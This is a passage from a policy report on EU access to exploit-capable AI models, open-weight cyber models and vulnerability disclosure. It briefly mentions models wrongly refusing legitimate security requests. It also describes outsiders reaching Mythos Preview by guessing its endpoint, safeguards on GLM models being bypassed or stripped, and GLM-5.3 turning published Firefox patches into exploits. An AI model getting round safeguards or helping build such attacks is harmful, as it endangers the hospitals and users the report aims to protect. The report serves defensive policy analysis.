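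The second applicant is therefore the firm the hospitals hire, a two-year-old company with seven employees. The Blueprint would class it as a cybersecurity provider. A large testing company can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or membership of an international association of response teams. A small firm without either can qualify if it has been in business for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can show a recent contract, report or client reference. The hospitals' firm meets all four conditions.

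The firm then needs a second approval to work on the hospitals' systems, because the first covers only its own. For a managed service, its staff must operate the model, review the results and give the hospitals only the finished report. Anthropic aims to make the first decision in two weeks and the second in about one. The firm should therefore allow at least three weeks, and longer at the moment because demand is high. Anthropic would give the firm access to any lower tier it qualifies for while it waits.

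These rules seem reasonable for a tool that can write exploits, but they could exclude qualified firms. For example, a firm founded eight months ago by two experienced testers would fail the one-year test. It could still get access by finding a flaw and being credited in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which takes time rather than money. The Blueprint could let a national CSIRT vouch for such a firm instead.

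It is harder to tell which tests belong in the highest tier. Anthropic reserves Specialized Access for high-risk tests of critical systems. Its examples are power grids and interbank transfers, but a test on a hospital network that keeps patients alive could plausibly qualify too. If it does, the US government would help decide whether a Belgian firm may use the model to test a Belgian hospital. A European power company's testers would almost certainly face that review. The Commission should ask for a clear boundary and for a European authority to take part in reviews of European infrastructure.

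Neither applicant has much recourse if the developer refuses. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days. The Blueprint could ask developers to explain each refusal or withdrawal and have a second person reconsider it, with a faster procedure for a hospital under attack.

### How many organisations should have access?

Every additional member gives outsiders another way to get in. The first outsiders to get into Mythos Preview were a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord, who did so on the day Anthropic announced the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined the contractor's access with a guess about where the model was, based on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI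 training company.

The Next Web reported that the group guessed the model's web address and proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members reportedly had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

The group needed no exceptional skill, and it still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. Either Anthropic's monitoring had not detected the intruders or nobody had shut them out. Foreign spies would have tried to keep their access secret. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also said China must already have got in, but he was guessing from how easily the Discord group had done it.

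A simple calculation illustrates Lindner's point about numbers. If each member had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. With 2,000, a leak would be practically certain. Nobody knows the true chance for each member, and it will differ between a bank and a small charity.

A leaked account is much less dangerous than stolen weights, however, because the developer can still watch the intruder and close the account. Members of these programmes never receive the weights, so giving the hospital group an account hardly adds to the risk that the weights will be stolen. Wider access can therefore be reasonably safe if developers detect misuse within hours, but the April leak is a reason to doubt that they always do. An outside evaluator could test this by deliberately misusing an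 approved account and timing the developer's response.

Limiting access to a small group also does harm. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities, but the group with access had about 200 members. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, which a small hospital has neither the staff nor the contacts to do. Early access to the best model also lets a security company offer customers something its smaller rivals cannot, so the developer in effect chooses which companies will grow.

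Price widens the gap in access. Under its April terms, Anthropic charges $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for use of Mythos Preview beyond the free credits for its first partners. A large bank can afford continuous scanning at these prices more easily than a hospital or a town hall can.

But not every hospital needs its own access to the strongest model. Most of a hospital's software comes from other companies, and the hospital cannot repair that software even if it finds flaws. An account in Ghent could protect all the hospitals that use the file-transfer program. An account at the national CSIRT or a shared IT provider could help hundreds of organisations that have nobody to operate a model. Who gets access should depend on how many others an applicant can protect.

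Anthropic's figure of 100 million people follows the same logic, but the threshold is too high for much of Europe. A program that runs the water supply of one small member state could never affect that many people. The EU could provide its own standard, such as whether an essential service in any member state depends on the applicant's software. National authorities can judge this much better than Anthropic can.

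Access should also widen on a timetable. Software makers, CSIRTs and maintainers of important open-source programs could get a model some weeks before its release, followed by operators of critical services and the firms that test them. Models that anyone can download may reach similar abilities in only four to seven months, and by then there is little point in keeping ordinary defenders out. The most permissive versions should stay restricted to named testers for longer, because most defenders can find and fix flaws without a finished exploit. These limits will slow down some honest work, and a few criminals will probably still get access.

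### If the US government cuts off access

The June order showed the risk of the EU depending on American models. Using a second American supplier would have helped only partly, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commission's Action Plan mentions three longer-term remedies but gives very little detail on dates or prices.

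| Remedy | Cost stated in the plan | Date stated in the plan | Would it help against a US order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint procurement | None | None | Hardly |
| Running models on EU computers | None | None | Yes, for models whose weights are already in Europe |
| Building European frontier models | Hundreds of billions of euros | None | Yes, once such a model exists |

Joint procurement means that member states would buy access together. The Commission says only that it will explore this. As a single large customer, member states could negotiate a lower price, European rules on data storage, and a promise of notice before the developer changes or withdraws a model. Small countries would benefit most. But a purchase cannot force a developer to serve a customer it considers unsafe, and OpenAI's terms state that a contract alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. A contract also cannot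 allow an American company to break an export control order, so joint procurement would do little to reduce political dependence.

The Commission also wants to let organisations run models for cyber defence at the EU's AI Factories, which are publicly supported AI computing centres. This could begin fairly soon with open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a copy that is already in Europe. For the strongest closed models, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to hand over the weights or install the model on a machine that the company itself controls. Developers will be reluctant because each extra copy increases the risk of theft, and the US government could forbid the transfer. Hosting a model in Europe also does little to secure access if an American company can switch it off remotely.

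A copy also becomes outdated quickly, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy showed. If the EU lost access to new models but kept an old copy, it could keep scanning its software. That would be a useful stopgap for a few weeks, but after six months attackers might well have something better.

Building European models would deal with the dependence directly, but it is by far the most expensive remedy. The Commission has begun with smaller steps. The EUROPA consortium won a competition for computing time to develop an advanced open-source model in all 24 EU languages, and the Commission is preparing a research initiative with France and Germany. It is also consulting governments and the European Investment Bank group about a new fund that would buy large stakes in strategic technology companies.

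The plan puts EU research and development funding for AI in cybersecurity at about €200 million through 2027, when the current budget period ends. That is at most a thousandth of what the Commission thinks frontier development would require, though the comparison is a little unfair because the money pays for defensive tools, not for training a frontier model. Such tools may be the better short-term investment, since hospitals can use them with whichever model is available, but they will not give the EU its own model by the time of the next US order.

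The Commission argues that not building a frontier model may cost even more than building one, and that this cost will grow as the gap widens. That could be right, but cybersecurity alone probably cannot justify the expense. The case also depends on what else Europe would use the models for, and on whether a European developer could catch up with companies that release a better model every few months. Attackers could also use an open-source model, so the EU would have to decide whether to publish its most capable one.

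The contingency plan in the Access Blueprint can help much sooner. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, all its other models kept working. An organisation whose scanning system was built to allow a change of model would have lost some ability that evening, but could have carried on with an older Claude model or another company's. The Commission could recommend that every organisation with access under the Blueprint build its system this way, and ENISA could test these systems once a year by switching off the best model for a day.

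## What can the EU do about models anyone can download?

The EU can influence an open-weight model before the developer publishes its weights, but hardly at all afterwards. It should therefore test such models before publication, press developers to delay publishing them, and assume that attackers will get them anyway. A ban would do little to stop criminals and would deprive hospitals and small software companies of a cheap tool they can run privately.

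### Why nobody can take a published model back

The access controls that Anthropic and OpenAI use work only because every request passes through the companies' own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but the AI Security Institute notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. If the developer discovers a danger later, it can publish a safer version but cannot delete the old one from other people's machines.

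Recent open-weight models have had few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was set. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the UK institute also found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of the institute's cyber tasks.

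### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap by matching an open-weight model with the closed model that did about as well on the same tests, then counting the months between their releases. The UK's AISI did this in July and again in December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry made a third estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, the Cyber ECI.

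| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | 70 single tasks |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | Progress through simulated networks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | CAISI's cyber tests |
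| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months | Cyber ECI |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months | Attacks on three new cyber ranges |

The estimates agree fairly well, given how different the tests are. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so it has since narrowed. The current gap is also close to the gap in general ability, which Epoch AI estimates has averaged four months since January 2026.

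The December comparison matters most because Mythos 5 is newer and far more capable than the Opus models. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over Doing Life, a small simulated company network, in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. There were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better, but the results make it unlikely that Kimi is far behind. Each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model could break into Zero Energy, the test range that both of OpenAI's Astra models had solved.

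A model that scores far below the leaders may be only months behind them. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a joint UK-US test, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three months later, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a leading American model from June, though on different tests.

Open-weight models can also attack software that people actually use. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws being repaired and built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing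 per version. The quickest attempt took 12 hours. Preparing the experiment cost much more, bringing the total for the Firefox project to over $100,000. Similar spending on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack.

### Does Europe have six months?

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, published by the Brussels think tank CEPS on 17 June 2026, argues that Europe has about six months after a dangerous closed model appears before an open model matches it. The figure is about right, but part of the evidence for it is weak. CEPS cites a lead of just 3.3% for the best closed model on the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks models by which answers people prefer and doesn't measure how well they can break into computer systems.

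A six-month deadline was slightly too long. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and by November anyone could download a model that did about as well on AISI's tests. CEPS had allowed up to 18 months for an open model to match Mythos in its pessimistic scenario.

It is less clear when open models caught up with the older Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that similarly capable models had already arrived, citing GLM-5.3. Barry's estimate would put GLM-5.3 at the level of the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Both could be right, since a model can be unusually good at writing exploits but weaker at other cyber tasks.

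European defenders had much less than six months to use Mythos 5 before its open equivalent appeared. The Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, about two months before Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, published the open model's weights. A large organisation can take that long to install a single patch. The time between a closed model's release and its open equivalent helps European defenders only if they have access to the closed model for most of it.

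Each time a stronger closed model appears, there is limited time before open-weight models match it. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it likely that open-weight models will match today's best closed ones in 2027.

### The case for open models

The company in Ghent could download GLM-5.3 and have it search the file-transfer program for flaws without sending the program's source code to anyone. The company could also have the model write an exploit without having to prove its identity or wait weeks for approval. The same lack of safeguards that helps criminals would also keep the model from wrongly refusing the company's requests.

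Open models can be much cheaper too. The AI Security Institute compared the prices of pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The comparison uses advertised prices and leaves out harder tasks, on which a cheap model may fail.

A hospital that runs a model privately can also keep patients' data on its own machines, but eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the hospital must then control access, keep logs and watch for misuse itself. Many small organisations cannot do this, and they may not have the hardware either. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has. A national CSIRT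 or a shared IT provider could run one copy for many hospitals.

Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of a model. When the US export order made Anthropic disable two models in June, an organisation running GLM-5.2 on its own server would have been unaffected. The European Commission wants operators of critical services to start using available models, including open ones, to find vulnerabilities. Hugging Face has already used open-weight models to defend itself against an attack, according to The Decoder.

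Most of the best open models are Chinese, so Europeans also need to know whether they can trust them. In October, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) confirmed that they had begun testing some of these models (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). ENISA was testing "a couple", and the JRC had included Chinese models in a wider study of the capabilities, limitations and risks of leading models. The JRC runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access.

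The tests may not show how dangerous the models are, since safety and security were not the JRC's main focus, according to an official. ENISA could fill part of the gap by measuring and publishing how often each model overlooks serious flaws or proposes unsafe patches. A hospital choosing a model needs this information more than a general ranking.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act partially exempts open-source models. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. The developer then need not write the technical documentation that others must keep for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models. A developer outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, whether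 or not they are based in the EU.

The exemption does not apply to models in the systemic-risk class. Their developers have the same duties as Anthropic or OpenAI, regardless of the licence. In practice, the duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

Some capable open models may fall below the computing threshold for this class, which is 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. In many large models, these are a fraction of the total. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. The Commission would have to designate such a model itself. If tests show that the model can write exploits on its own, the Commission should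 do so before the developer publishes the weights.

A foreign developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that acts for it. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists, keep a copy, answer the AI Office's questions and cooperate with it. If the developer breaks the Act, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials someone to contact, but neither the representative nor the developer controls copies on other people's computers. An order to recall the model would stop the developer from offering it but would not affect those copies.

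CEPS recounts that Italy banned the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but people could still freely download the model's weights. CEPS concludes that EU rules apply to foreign developers but cannot control the weights themselves.

### Before the weights are out

Evaluation is most useful at this stage, and testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards. A developer of a closed model can argue that screening makes a dangerous ability acceptable, but this argument is much weaker for an open model because anyone who downloads it can run it without the screening. If a model can take over a well-protected test network, the AI Office should ask why its developer needs to publish the weights now rather than some months later.

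Z.ai has shown that a short delay before release is possible. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model during this time, and that Z.ai then published it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The delay gave defenders time, but it did not make the model safe, because the safeguards remained easy to bypass.

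Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service about a month before publishing its weights. Staged release is more useful than a private test, because the developer can watch for misuse while defenders everywhere scan their own software. ENISA could have tested the model in October without special permission. However, two weeks is too short for most hospitals to install patches. For models above an agreed level of cyber ability, the EU could ask developers to wait at least 60 days between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights, which would cover one ordinary patching cycle even at a slow organisation.

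The Commission could require such a delay for a systemic-risk model on the EU market if it had serious evidence of danger. It would have the most influence over European developers, such as France's Mistral, which sells open-weight models. The EU also gives the EUROPA consortium computing time to build an open-weight model, and could make staged release a condition of that support. A Chinese company could still publish its model's weights in China.

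The EU needs some form of agreement to cover those companies. The European Commission plans to work on frontier AI with "like-minded partners", which would suit sharing test results with Britain and the United States but leaves out China, where the strongest open models come from. A modest deal with China might cover early testing and 60 days' notice. Both sides have a reason to agree, since both have hospitals to protect, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 without any such deal. CEPS thinks access to the large European market could encourage developers to adopt responsible habits. But one developer that refuses can undo the benefit for everyone, and negotiations between governments may well take longer than the four to seven months before the next model arrives.

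### After the weights are out

CEPS wants the EU to regulate sites where programmers share code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, because most downloads pass through them. The Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to accept and deal with reports of illegal content, so CEPS's claim that Hugging Face has no regulatory mandate is slightly overstated. But it is unclear whether a model that breaks the AI Act counts as illegal content.

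The EU could reasonably require that, before hosting a new model in the systemic-risk class, a site ask the developer for proof that it has notified the Commission and evaluated the model. This would cost little and would make it harder to publish a dangerous model by accident. Removing a model later does much less good, because copies spread through other sites and file-sharing networks within hours. Removal may even harm honest users, who would have to get the model from less reliable sites where somebody may have tampered with it.

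Cloud companies may be a better place for controls, because a model as large as GLM-5.3 needs expensive chips even after it has been downloaded. Many users will rent those chips or pay a company to run the model for them. A company that runs the model can see users' requests, but at present it may not act on them. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or intervened while the model developed attacks on Firefox. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but they say a real attacker's requests would have looked much the same.

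The EU could require companies that run powerful models for customers to check who those customers are, keep basic records and suspend accounts used in attacks. Companies that only rent out machines should not have to monitor everything customers do on them, because a hospital using an open model, for example, would then lose the privacy that made the model attractive. These companies could still verify identities and act on reports from a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). A well-funded criminal group could avoid these checks by buying its own chips, using stolen accounts or renting from a provider outside the EU. Smaller groups would find this harder, and they gain the most from a model that makes up for skills they lack.

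None of these controls would stop a foreign intelligence service or a determined gang, so the EU also has to prepare its hospitals and software makers for attackers with open models. The Firefox attacks show where some of that preparation can start. To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine a recently repaired flaw with one that nobody had reported. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about the second flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers also recommend that software makers keep repairs out of public code until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an exploit.

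## How can flaws be reported and fixed when AI finds them in bulk?

AI models now find flaws much faster than people can repair them, so the EU should put most of its effort into repair. Maintainers need fewer, better reports and the money or staff to deal with them. The reporting duty that took effect in September 2026 will do little to reduce the backlog, because it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

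### How disclosure works

Suppose a researcher in Lisbon uses an AI model to find a broken check in a file-transfer program made by a company in Ghent. She confirms on a test copy that the flaw is real and sends the company a private report with the steps to reproduce it. The company repeats those steps and judges how serious the flaw is. It then agrees with her on an embargo, a period in which neither of them publishes the details, and writes a patch. The company releases the patch with an advisory, a notice to customers listing the affected versions. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a worldwide catalogue.

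The researcher who finds a flaw publishes the technical details once customers have had time to install the patch. According to Anthropic, the long-standing convention is to publish 90 days after discovering the flaw or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch is released.

If a company ignores someone who reports a flaw, that person can turn to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) that acts as a go-between. Under Article 12 of the European Union's NIS2 Directive, the CSIRT finds the right contact, helps the person who reported the flaw and negotiates the timetable for disclosing it, including when the flaw affects several companies' products. It must let people report anonymously if they ask to.

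This procedure worked fairly well when a report took an expert days to prepare. Now a maintainer may receive dozens at once, and some will be wrong or repeat earlier reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports among Anthropic's findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner because they did not consider the reported issues vulnerabilities.

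Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real. That could be true even if curl's maintainers are right, since a report can describe a real mistake in the code that no attacker could exploit, but maintainers still have to read it. The curl project had already closed its reward scheme in January 2026 after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, according to CERT-EU.

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who do this work in the evenings. Some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need more time to design patches, according to a company statement that longform.social quotes.

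A fixed 90-day embargo makes the problem worse. If a volunteer gets a hundred reports on the same day, they all have the same deadline. Publishing the details then would expose users of any program that still has no patch, but waiting longer gives criminals with a similar model more time to find the same flaw. The number of duplicate reports suggests that separate searches find the same flaw quite often, although Anthropic's own scans may have found some flaws twice.

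The embargo can also end too early for the people who install patches. A hospital that takes 60 days to install one would run the flawed program for 15 days after the finder published the details. More frequent patches may not help such a hospital much. CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026) reports that organisations told ENISA they expect more patches to interrupt their services more often.

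### How many of the flaws have been fixed?

The best public figures come from Anthropic's records of its work on open-source software. In early November, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in these records, of which 217 (0.6%) were marked as fixed. This percentage greatly understates how quickly maintainers fix flaws, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings.

A fairer comparison uses only the flaws that Anthropic had reported. As of 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects, or 6%, according to Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026). They had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones, or 14%. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 repairs and 2,096 flaws marked as reported to maintainers. By that measure, maintainers had fixed about a tenth.

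At least 72% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May missed the usual 90-day deadline for repair, if its records are complete. It had reported 1,596 flaws by that date, and by early September it had marked 449 findings as fixed, withdrawn or duplicates. Even if all 449 were among the 1,596, the other 1,147 had gone more than three months without a recorded repair. An average repair time would be misleading while most of the flaws remain open, because it would include only the quick repairs.

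Anthropic's public ledger may undercount repaired flaws, because it went without an update from May until early September and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) finds that VulnCheck's criticism is partly justified but partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. It also points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Companies that control their code and pay engineers to maintain it can fix flaws quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

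For volunteers, though, the gap between findings and repairs is growing. From September to November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded just 15 more repairs. Late record-keeping could explain part of that difference, but hardly all of it.

### What happens to a growing queue

Suppose finders report 500 valid flaws a week in software that European hospitals use, and its makers repair 300. The backlog grows by 200 a week and reaches 10,400 after a year. If the makers repair flaws in the order they were reported, a flaw reported at the end of that year will wait almost 35 weeks. Flaws reported after about the 19th week will not be repaired within the 90-day deadline.

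Ranking the reports changes which flaws are left waiting, though the backlog stays just as long. In Anthropic's open-source scan, the model rated about 27% of its findings as high or critical. At that rate, 135 of the 500 weekly reports would be serious. If 50 of those affected systems that attackers can reach from the internet, the makers could treat them as urgent, repair them first, and still have time for 250 others each week.

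| How the makers choose | Backlog after a year | Urgent flaws in the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 10,400 | 1,040 |
| Urgent flaws first | 10,400 | 0 |
| Urgent flaws first, but they misjudge one in five | 10,400 | About 226 |

So even fairly poor ranking would remove most of the urgent flaws from the backlog. Ranking stops working if more than 300 urgent flaws arrive each week, because the makers cannot fix that many.

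Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, which is another reason to rank them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had exploited 1% of the vulnerabilities found by AI. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The true number is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, but a maker that treats all 442 as equally urgent is likely to waste a lot of time.

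It is harder to know in advance which flaws attackers will choose. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (Ruohonen, 2026) studied 1,510 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Their median severity was above eight on a ten-point scale, and a widely used scoring system gave them an average 56% chance of exploitation within 30 days. These results support using severity and predicted exploitation to rank flaws, but the paper leaves open whether the scores can identify such flaws before attackers exploit them.

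The hospital needs to rank flaws differently from the software maker. A flaw in its file-transfer server may need a patch the same day, while the same flaw on an isolated test machine can wait for the next monthly update. CERT-EU advises organisations to deal with critical flaws in exposed systems within days. The European Commission wants EU-wide guidance on which flaws makers should repair first and which patches users should install first. The guidance should also cover minor flaws that become dangerous in combination, since AI models are good at combining them.

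### The duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities in their products. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Makers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as a break-in that lets someone insert malicious code into an update.

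| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a patch or other remedy | Within a month of the fuller report |

Suppose the hospital tells the company in Ghent at nine on a Monday morning that someone has stolen patients' files through the broken check. The company has until nine on Tuesday to send an early warning listing where in the EU it knows its program is available. By nine on Thursday it must describe the product, the flaw and the attack in general terms, and say what customers can do to protect themselves. The deadline for the final report depends on when the patch is ready, so if the patch takes two months, the report may come ten weeks after the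 attack.

The company files its report on the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA runs. The report goes to the Belgian CSIRT and ENISA at the same time, and the CSIRT passes it on to its counterparts in other countries where the program is available. The company also has to warn affected customers. If it takes too long, the CSIRT can warn them itself.

A CSIRT may delay passing a report on, though the company cannot delay sending it. The conditions are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). The risk of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and limits on who may see the report must not be enough to contain it. In addition, one of these must be true:

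- The company expects to have a patch or other remedy within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough detail for someone to build an exploit.
- The other CSIRTs can protect their countries with only part of the report.
- The CSIRT is already handling the flaw as a go-between in a coordinated disclosure.

A CSIRT can also withhold a report from another CSIRT that cannot keep it secret, for instance because that team has just been hacked or relies on outdated software. If attackers break into the platform, CSIRTs can stop using it to share reports until ENISA has secured it.

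These delays do not normally affect ENISA. But the company can ask in its 72-hour report that ENISA receive only general information if attackers have used the flaw in just one member state, if sharing the details would harm that state's essential interests, or if spreading them would create an imminent high risk. ENISA can then recommend sharing the full details if it sees a danger to the whole EU market.

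### How has the platform worked so far?

The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began, but its first version requires a lot of manual work. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that companies have to type each notification into a web form because their own systems cannot send one automatically. The form was available only in English at launch. A company that chooses the wrong country's CSIRT may have to submit its report again, with less of its 24 hours left.

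The reporting platform sensibly lets a company file up to 20 notifications before the CSIRT has confirmed that its representative works for it, so paperwork need not delay an urgent warning. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, an upgrade on 20 October changed how companies add further representatives. ENISA has apparently not published how many notifications it has received, so it is too early to say whether the platform speeds up repairs. ENISA should publish monthly totals and the typical time from first warning to patch.

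Filing reports by hand is tolerable while companies have few exploited flaws to report. If AI makes such attacks much more common, staff at a company with many products could spend the first day filling in forms when its engineers need their help. Automatic filing should therefore be the next improvement.

### What the duty leaves out

The largest gap is flaws that someone has found but nobody has yet used in an attack. If Anthropic finds the broken check and reports it to the company in Ghent, neither company has to tell a CSIRT. That holds even if the model writes a working exploit in a test, because the Act's recitals exclude discoveries made in good faith. Almost all of Anthropic's 37,966 findings therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

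The company can also report only the attacks it knows about, so a spy who copies the hospital's files without leaving a trace will go unreported. Ruohonen adds that the Act gives little guidance on what counts as reliable evidence of exploitation. One company might report as soon as it sees suspicious entries in a customer's records, while another waits for an investigator to confirm the attack.

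The reporting duty only partly covers open-source software. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says the duty applies to open-source stewards, organisations that support the development of such software for commercial use, to the extent that they take part in development. Markovic says it begins for them on 11 December 2027. Volunteers who maintain a small program without selling it are neither manufacturers nor stewards, so the duty does not cover them.

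Anyone may voluntarily report an unexploited flaw to a CSIRT or ENISA, but the platform will accept these reports only in a later phase. CSIRTs may handle mandatory reports first, which makes sense when staff are scarce.

An EU requirement to report every serious flaw would probably do more harm than good at the moment. CSIRTs would receive thousands of reports about flaws that only the software's makers can repair, and officials would have to protect all those reports from theft. The makers lack people to do the repairs, and sending copies of the reports to EU bodies would not provide any.

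A more useful duty under the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to deal effectively with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, which must normally be at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix they have written. So if the company in Ghent fixes an open-source library inside its program, the volunteer who maintains the library will get both the report and the fix. Large companies could start reporting flaws and sharing fixes this way now.

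### The EU Vulnerability Database

Once a flaw is public, defenders can look it up in the European Union Vulnerability Database, which ENISA set up under NIS2. Each entry describes the flaw, its severity and the products affected. It also links to a patch or, if there is none, gives advice on reducing the risk. Unlike the reporting platform, the database is open to everyone. After a company fixes a flaw it reported through the platform, ENISA adds the flaw to the database if the company agrees.

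European authorities do not yet coordinate many vulnerability disclosures. Ruohonen counted 1,291 vulnerabilities that CSIRTs or ENISA had coordinated. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, handled more of them than all the other public authorities combined. Poland came second, and Finland and Slovakia handled a few. ENISA's share was about 2.1%. The count may miss cases in which a CSIRT helped a finder without itself registering the flaw, but it suggests that many national teams have little practice in work that AI could suddenly increase.

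None of those 1,291 flaws was on the database's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Ruohonen takes this as a sign that European authorities have not been checking whether attackers are using the flaws they coordinate. The new reporting duty should help, because it gives CSIRTs evidence of attacks that they previously had to look for themselves.

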